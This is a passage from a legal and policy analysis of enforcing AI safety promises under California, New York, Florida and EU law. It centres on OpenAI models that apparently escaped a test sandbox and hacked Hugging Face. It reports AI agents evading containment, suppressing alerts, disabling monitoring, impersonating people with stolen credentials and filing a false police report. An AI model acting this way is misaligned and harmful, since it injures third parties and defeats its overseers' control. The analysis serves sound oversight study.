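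Few people read a safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot. This is a problem for private plaintiffs in California, who generally have to show that they relied on a misleading statement to sue over it. The Attorney General does not have to show reliance, but OpenAI could still argue that customers did not care how it tested models they could not yet buy.

Deception law also protects the people a company misleads, who may not be the people it harms. If a developer falsely tells its customers that its test environment is secure, and a model escapes and damages a stranger's computers, the state can sue on behalf of the misled customers. That suit would only indirectly address the danger to everyone else.

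A company can avoid much of this legal risk by promising less. A developer that publishes detailed assurances gives prosecutors far more statements to check against its records than a rival that says almost nothing. This is a drawback of relying on deception law, since outsiders need companies to describe their safety measures in order to judge them. The drawback is smaller where a statute requires disclosure, because companies can't then choose to say nothing.

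### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, in a supposedly isolated environment with the usual safety filters switched off. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test answers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

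SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. According to KQED, the law's reporting duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called in August for the law to go further, a year after lobbying against the bill.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation that month. He served a subpoena on the company on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it on 16 November.

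### California's claims against OpenAI

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta sues OpenAI Group PBC, the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees it. He quotes or paraphrases several of OpenAI's assurances that he considers misleading. OpenAI said it monitored its models robustly and tested them in research environments strong enough to stop them from breaking out. It also assured the public that it ran its experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight.

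These assurances describe what OpenAI was doing at the time, so they are a stronger basis for a claim than a statement about its mission. To rebut them, Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI itself says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also says the company broke its own internal policies.

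OpenAI could reply that "robust" is a matter of degree and that one escape does not prove the monitoring was poor. The state can answer by citing the company's admission to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How much that admission helps the state depends on what happened each time. Bonta says OpenAI will not provide those details and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

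*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) summarises the legal grounds, including a less familiar deception claim in which California also treats the agents' own trickery, such as impersonation and the use of stolen credentials, as fraudulent conduct by OpenAI. The claim is easier to make because the UCL does not require intent. But a server that accepts a stolen password is not a member of the public, so a court may doubt that a law about misleading consumers covers it.

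California's unfairness claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said. The state argues that it is unfair to develop highly capable models without safeguards that match the risk. If a court accepted this, a developer could be in breach even if it had promised nothing. Deciding which safeguards are enough would be difficult, because there is no settled engineering standard for containing an AI agent. The judge would have to work one out from expert testimony.

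#### The public-nuisance theory

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and a public authority can then ask a court to order its removal, known as abatement. The authority does not need to show that those people bought anything from the defendant or believed anything it said.

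Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests put any computer connected to the internet at risk, and that other people should not have to pay to protect themselves. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) reports that the state fears interference with power grids, hospitals, emergency infrastructure and financial institutions. Bonta compared AI models to cars and toys, saying the law is "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

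Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products.

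California's case against OpenAI fits the older idea of a nuisance better than either of these. The state objects to what OpenAI did with models under its own control, as it might object to a factory that lets chemicals leak into a river, rather than to what customers did with a product they bought. But the known victims are separate organisations attacked at different times, so OpenAI can argue that the public as a whole was not injured. The state therefore has to rely heavily on the risk of future attacks. It points to other attacks that came to light after July, including one on a foreign government's health database and one in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

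#### Why SB 53 is missing

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and the Civil Code's nuisance provisions. Vinyas lists nuisance, deception and unfairness as the grounds for the UCL claim and does not mention SB 53. By that account, Bonta has not based the claim on a breach of SB 53, although the UCL's ban on unlawful practices lets him base claims on breaches of other statutes.

The omission is striking because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. But those policies may not be part of its published framework, and July's attack fell far short of the statute's threshold for a catastrophic risk. A prosecutor with a broad law about deception has little reason to start with a narrow one that no court has interpreted. The case shows that California can pursue a developer over conduct that its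 AI statute barely covers, but it will probably do little to settle what SB 53's central duty means.

#### The remedies and OpenAI's reply

California wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, a compliance-industry guide, puts the civil penalties at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

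The total penalty then depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control, the maximum for the two defendants would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted misleading messages to customers, the total could be very large. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. Deterring the company in the earlier invented example would take a sanction of about $333 million, or roughly 133,000 violations at $2,500 each.

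A court could also order OpenAI to surrender any profits from testing unreleased models carelessly, though it is hard to say how much of the company's income comes from this. An injunction could do more for safety by forbidding certain tests until the company can contain them. Its value would depend on how precisely the judge wrote it and whether anyone could check that OpenAI complied.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". According to Boone, he added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with the allegation of stonewalling.

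OpenAI's objection that it is being singled out is a weak answer to a charge of deception, though it may have some political force. If other developers also misled the public, California could sue them too. The objection could even help the state, because OpenAI should have foreseen a danger that every laboratory had identified. It is more relevant to a charge of unfairness, where a court might ask whether OpenAI's precautions were worse than those of its competitors.

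The state has also drawn on what OpenAI has disclosed since July. Bonta cites the company's report that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its later research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Companies may conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. A court could make that less likely by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty.

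### Florida's suit and the non-profits' suit

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June over harm to people who use ChatGPT. On 12 November, four non-profits sued five developers at once in a San Francisco court, and California sued in the same court four days later.

| | California | Florida | Four non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI's business and its foundation | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
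| Main complaint | Unsafe testing of AI agents | Harm to ChatGPT users | Development of models that nobody can reliably control |
| Legal basis | UCL and public nuisance | State deceptive-practices act, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance | UCL |
| Remedies sought | Injunction, abatement, penalties and surrender of profits | Injunction, penalties, damages and surrender of profits | Injunction |

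Florida's case is closer to ordinary consumer protection. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, aided mass shooters and made children dependent on it, and contrasts these harms with OpenAI's marketing. The statements it challenges range from the vague claim that safety is "core to our mission" to more specific assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The state also objects that OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT running a farm or fixing a car without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

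The people who heard these claims are largely the people whom Florida says ChatGPT harmed, so Florida does not have to link claims made to customers with harm to strangers, as California must. Its nuisance claim is weaker, however, because it targets a lawful product on public sale. Oklahoma's court said nuisance law should not reach such products, although that decision does not bind Florida's judges.

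Florida also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable because it says he chose which features went into ChatGPT and approved the conduct it is suing over. An executive may take a penalty more seriously if he has to pay it himself than if the company can treat it as a business expense. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims in the suit and reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each violation, four times the rate in California. The state disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

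The non-profits go much further and want to halt development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former Attorney General of New Jersey. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the developers have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm. It cites the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

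The non-profits' argument relies more on the companies' warnings than on their reassurances. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and similar remarks by Altman and Elon Musk. Such statements help to show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are little evidence of deception, since a company that publicly warns of catastrophe has hardly hidden the risk. The non-profits would therefore do better to argue that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair.

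Private plaintiffs must first show that they have standing. Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the general public. California's voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property as a result of the practice they are suing over. Fear of what an AI model might do, however reasonable, does not meet this requirement.

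Organisations have one promising way around this. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a group can have standing if it spends its own resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. The association's staff had spent at least 200 hours dealing with an insurer's policy on referrals. Money spent on the lawsuit does not count, so each non-profit would need to show other work it took on because of the developers' conduct. That should be easier for the Alliance for Secure AI, which focuses entirely on AI, than for the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online.

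Even a plaintiff with standing may not get the order it wants. Private plaintiffs under the UCL can obtain injunctions and the return of money they lost, but a judge has wide discretion over what to forbid. It would be extraordinary for a single state court to halt the work of five of the world's largest AI developers, particularly as their competitors could continue. A narrower order about containing agents during tests is more plausible. These questions of standing, nuisance and remedy remain open, and California's suit is only weeks old.

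### What general enforcers choose to enforce

Because private persons cannot sue under the FTC Act, EPIC could only ask the agency to act on its complaint about OpenAI. The FTC decides which cases to bring, and its priorities change with its leadership. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and obtained an order against the company. A year later, although Section 5 of the Act had not changed, the agency set the order aside under new leadership, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI.

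In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how deception law applies to AI and when it overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement that would apply deception law to the ideological steering of outputs. This has some basis in ordinary deception law. If a company tells users that its model gives neutral answers while secretly training it to favour one political party, its conduct could meet all three elements of deception.

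When the company has made no such promise, it is hard to identify a reasonable consumer whom it has misled, because every developer shapes what its models say and users disagree about which answers are neutral. The training methods that shape a model's answers also make it refuse to help with a biological weapon, and a company might hesitate to add a legitimate safeguard if an official could later call it ideological. It is also unclear whether the government may police such choices at all. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own vision of ideological balance, but it has not decided how far that protection extends to the output of AI models.

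The policy statement is only a proposal and would not bind the courts, but it suggests where the FTC may direct its limited staff. If its lawyers are investigating political bias, they have less time to check whether developers tested their models for loss of control. The law firm that argued in 2023 that the FTC could enforce the White House pledges was probably right, but the agency may choose not to enforce them.

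State attorneys general can fill part of the gap, but they have priorities too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more of them filed separate but coordinated suits against the company on 14 October, using the same outside lawyers and large identical passages. Those suits, like Florida's, mainly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. Of these ten state cases, only California's centres on loss of control. Voters elect most state attorneys general, and a parent whose child has been harmed is likely to complain to one. A badly guarded experiment seldom leads to such a complaint, and even California's investigation began only after Hugging Face had found the intruder in its own systems.

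## State laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

Consumer-protection law applies to a safety promise only if the promise misled people. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that departs from its framework breaks the law even if it misled no one. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Both accusations show that whether a company has broken the law depends heavily on what it wrote in its framework.

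### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a company could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it sees fit.

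The company must also publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer only has to give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

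SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not misdescribe their compliance with their own frameworks. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission's test for deception, the law does not require the state to show that a statement was likely to influence a customer. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, but this exemption does not cover the duty to follow the framework. A company that breaks its framework because it honestly misread it still violates the law, though the mistake could reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

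The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish a required transparency report faces no penalty under SB 53. The law also does not provide for an injunction against a company that breaks its framework. The Attorney General might still obtain one under California's Unfair Competition Law, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies intact.

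### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of the wording of California's law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
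|---|---|---|
| Large developers covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Framework | Describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Duty to follow the framework | Yes | Yes |
| False or misleading statements | Banned, with a good-faith exemption | The same |
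| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General; the Act creates no private right of action |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to write further rules | None over the content of frameworks | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

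The words "in detail" give New York a somewhat better argument against a framework that contains only generalities. The new office could strengthen that argument by issuing a rule on how much detail is enough. It may also consider requiring companies to publish more information. But the office can only make rules that implement the Act, and the Act doesn't require any particular safety test, so a court might strike down a rule that required one.

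New York also requires each large developer to pay a share of the office's costs and to file a statement that lists its ownership and contacts but does not cover the safety of its models. Operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement is illegal and carries a penalty of $1,000 a day.

### What legislators removed from the bills

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the near-final bill, calls it "very light-touch" and lists the changes lawmakers made to answer its opponents. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also added the good-faith exemption and removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers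 the law covers.

Lawmakers also removed a requirement for independent audits. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required a yearly audit of whether each large developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, with a summary sent to the Attorney General. The committee had set the start date at 2030 to allow time for growth in what its earlier analysis of SB 53 called "the nascent industry of AI auditors." Without the audits, the state has no routine way to check whether a developer has kept a promise when there is no public evidence either way.

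A smaller deletion may have mattered as much. The earlier version required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", which would have given a court some basis for rejecting a vague framework. The final version requires only that they describe how they approach testing.

New York made similar cuts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law-firm briefing, reports that the original penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that the final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The bill that passed in June 2025 also prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the developer's own framework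 said. The current Act has no equivalent prohibition.

Hochul said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was reasonable, since the "unreasonable risk" standard would have left companies guessing what a court would accept. But under the replacement, the duties are specific only if companies choose to write specific safety frameworks.

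### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of serious security flaws. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. The company therefore could not rule it out and applied the category as a precaution.

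The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, said the High rating triggered a duty OpenAI had not met. The group argued that the framework also required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) describes these as safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, so the dispute concerned OpenAI's own use of the model as well as its release to customers.

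OpenAI gave its answer in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards before internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task over a long period without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

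If the attorney general brought a case, a court would first have to decide which document SB 53 made binding. OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties in May, so it might argue that the Preparedness Framework had no legal force in February. That defence would be risky because, unless OpenAI could point to another framework it had already published by then, it would be admitting that it had broken the law by having none.

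The court would then have to interpret the wording, and SB 53 contains no rule for reading an unclear framework. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state. They also tend to read unclear penal laws in the defendant's favour, and OpenAI could ask for the same treatment because it would face a penalty. The court might decide the matter based on emails showing how OpenAI's staff had understood the requirement.

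Two critics saw no ambiguity in OpenAI's wording. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group that had sponsored SB 53, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and wrote about the release in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Neither is neutral, but OpenAI had conceded that its wording could be read their way.

OpenAI might lose even on its own reading. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on the command line. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Mowshowitz argued that a company that cannot rule out a dangerous capability should assume the model has it. His criticism is stronger because OpenAI had followed that rule for cybersecurity in the same report.

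The state would still normally have to prove either that the framework required the same caution about autonomy or that the model was autonomous enough to trigger the safeguards. Without a good test, the second would be much harder to prove. A developer could therefore reduce its legal risk by promising safeguards for a capability and then failing to develop a way to measure it.

OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it had the disputed safeguards anyway. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

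OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by narrowing the wording of its framework as late as the day before the release, because SB 53 requires no notice before a change to a framework takes effect. Instead, it put its interpretation in a system card and promised to clarify the framework later.

California's Department of Justice told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI that November over other conduct, using consumer-protection and nuisance law.

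### The missing risk tiers

The second complaint depends less on interpretation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, commits the company to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company must place the model in one of three "risk tiers" in each category, each with different safeguards.

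The Midas Project said in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements.

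That reply is more convincing for some categories than for others. OpenAI assessed Astra's cyber capabilities and rated them "Critical", its highest level, so a court might accept that it had done the promised work under a different label. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control. If so, OpenAI could not have met its promise in that category by following the older framework.

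OpenAI could also argue that it had promised to assign the tiers but not to publish them. It may have assessed loss of control privately. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it makes under its framework, along with their results. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it made the assessment, and it seems to have broken its framework if it didn't. It could defend itself by showing that a summary appeared elsewhere in its reports, or that it had lawfully redacted the details and explained why.

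Harmful manipulation is different because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. OpenAI might therefore have had to assess manipulation under its framework without having to publish the result. A court would have to go through the promises category by category.

It would also have to count the violations. Counting each release as one violation would give three violations and a maximum penalty of $3 million, while counting each missing tier separately would give twelve and $12 million. OpenAI could argue for a lower number by claiming that the GPT-5.6 preview and the final GPT-5.6 were versions of a single model. SB 53 does not define a violation, so the first judgment on this point could affect the penalties in every later case.

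### Companies write the rules they have to follow

Both complaints were possible because OpenAI had made fairly specific promises. A company can easily break a promise to put every model in one of three tiers, but it can almost never break a promise to "consider loss-of-control risks where appropriate". In the deterrence condition set out earlier, vague wording lowers q, the chance that an enforcer can prove a breach, and SB 53 lets the company that would pay the penalty choose the wording. Mowshowitz objects that the law therefore punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them.

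xAI shows how much a number can expose a company. Model Republic, whose essay sets out the Midas Project's own findings, reports that xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but the same release a few months later could have led to a straightforward case. A lawyer advising xAI today would have good reason to recommend deleting the number.

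Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. Model Republic describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework. The company may have had sensible reasons to keep the two documents separate, since it can experiment more easily with a detailed voluntary policy when each mistake isn't a violation.

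SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary policy, because its ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have completed a test under that policy, the state could sue over the claim, but it could not sue merely because Anthropic had skipped the test.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has defended holding developers to their own frameworks. According to Model Republic, he argues that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. Regulators' lack of knowledge is a serious problem. Even OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy in February 2026, and a state agency would have been unlikely to write one.

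Disclosure can gradually give regulators information they lack. The frameworks show how different companies define the same danger, and the transparency reports show whether they assessed it. SB 53 has already produced some of this evidence. The Midas Project found the missing tiers by comparing documents that OpenAI had published, without needing a subpoena or a whistleblower. Before SB 53, a company could have avoided this comparison by publishing less.

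The defence works better as an argument for starting with disclosure than for stopping there. Once several companies have shown that they can assess loss of control before each release, a legislature no longer has to invent the requirement and could order every large developer to do the assessment, while letting each choose its method. New York is better equipped than California to make that change. From 2028 its new office must report every year and may recommend changes to the Act. California's technology department must also make annual recommendations, but SB 53 requires them only on which models and developers the law should cover.

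### Whether a $1 million penalty deters

Model Republic put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in spring 2026. SB 53's maximum penalty is 0.005 per cent of that, or roughly 26 minutes of revenue. Revenue has probably grown since, which would make the penalty an even smaller share.

It is more useful to compare the penalty with the cost of keeping the promise. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 2 per cent, and a fifth of the extra revenue would be profit (both percentages are invented), each day of delay would cost the company about $220,000. If the state were certain to detect and prove a breach, a $1 million penalty would make it worth waiting up to four and a half days to finish a promised test. With the earlier invented chances of 0.3 for detection and 0.5 for proof, that falls to about 16 hours.

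That is close to Mowshowitz's estimate. He wrote that he would not have delayed GPT-5.3-Codex by even a day to avoid the fines. The $10 million maximum in the earlier bill would have justified a delay of about 46 days if enforcement were certain, or a week at the lower odds of enforcement. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation would justify about two weeks if enforcement were certain, or two days at the lower odds. Many safety tests take longer than these delays, so none of these penalties alone would make a purely profit-seeking company finish a slow one.

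The calculation assumes one violation and leaves out damage to reputation, the cost of a lawsuit and any injunction. A company that broke the same promise with every release could face a much larger total. SB 53 may increase the damage to reputation, because the public can understand "OpenAI broke the law" more easily than "OpenAI departed from its Preparedness Framework". Mowshowitz considers this the law's main advantage. However, a watchdog's accusation does less damage than a judgment, and OpenAI continued to release models after both complaints.

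### Pressure to strengthen the laws and to displace them

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53, a bill it had earlier opposed. The change of position may be sincere, and it also suits OpenAI, which already publishes a good deal, because a stronger law would bind rivals that publish less. California's legislature ends its regular session on 31 August in even-numbered years, so little time was left to write and pass a new bill in 2026.

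The federal government has been trying to curb such laws through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that the order was meant to prevent 50 conflicting state regimes. Companies can reasonably complain about such conflicts in general, but the complaint is weaker for these two laws because New York copied California's text.

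An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration has to persuade a court that the statute violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new law. New York's legislators may have reduced the constitutional risk by limiting the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, since the Constitution restricts a state's power to regulate business outside its borders. MultiState makes a similar point.

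On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended legislation to Congress that, according to Model Republic, would preempt state AI laws without creating any federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. Congress has not enacted the proposal, and SB 53 remains in force. If Congress did enact it, developers could again be free to ignore their own published frameworks. State attorneys general might still be able to sue over deceptive safety claims, depending on how broadly Congress worded the preemption.

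## How the European Union enforces its rules on general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable models whether or not they have promised anything, whereas California and New York hold a developer mainly to what its own framework promises. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties. By 6 December it had demanded information from many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but had announced no formal proceedings or fines.

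### Duties for the most capable models

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Any company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are those whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for the company.

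artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 55* sets out the extra duties. A developer must evaluate the model by methods that reflect the state of the art, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and cyberattack, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The duties have applied since August 2025, though according to the European Commission developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

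A developer that did not test for loss of control would have to show how else it had assessed that risk, even if it had never promised to run such a test. The weakness is that Article 55 does not specify any particular test, so a court would first have to decide what the state of the art was when the company released the model.

### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that fills in much of this detail. Its safety chapter commits signatories to write a safety framework, send it to the AI Office and report on each model's risks before release. Until official European standards exist, Article 55 lets signatories rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". *EU's AI Act enters new enforcement phase* (2025)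 reports that Google signed with reservations and Meta refused. Meta has the same duties under the Act as Google, so by refusing it mainly gave up a convenient way to prove that it meets them.

The Code is not legally binding, even on its signatories. If a signatory skips a test that its framework promised, the Commission still has to prove a breach of Article 55, and the company can reply that a different test was sufficient. California would have an easier case under SB 53. However, a developer can end its duty under that law by deleting the promise, which would not help it in the EU.

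The Commission has also published guidelines on how it interprets the model rules. They show companies what to expect from the AI Office, but they are not binding either, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject the Commission's reading.

### A case from the first request to the fine

If a developer releases a model in the EU without testing it for loss of control, a business that builds on the model might alert the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets such businesses file a formal complaint. The AI Act gives injured people no right to damages, and the Commission has withdrawn its separate proposal for an AI liability directive.

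The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue, which is a discussion with the company before any formal demand. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Commission can then send a request for information, which can cover the documents the developer has to keep and anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer just for giving an incomplete answer.

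If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The systemic-risk ground applies particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says evaluators may get the same access as the developer's employees, including to the source code and model weights. The European Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months.

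Under *Article 93*, the Commission can next ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Oddly, the general power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a developer skipped a test, the Commission would therefore have to complete an evaluation first, restrict the model, or go straight to a fine.

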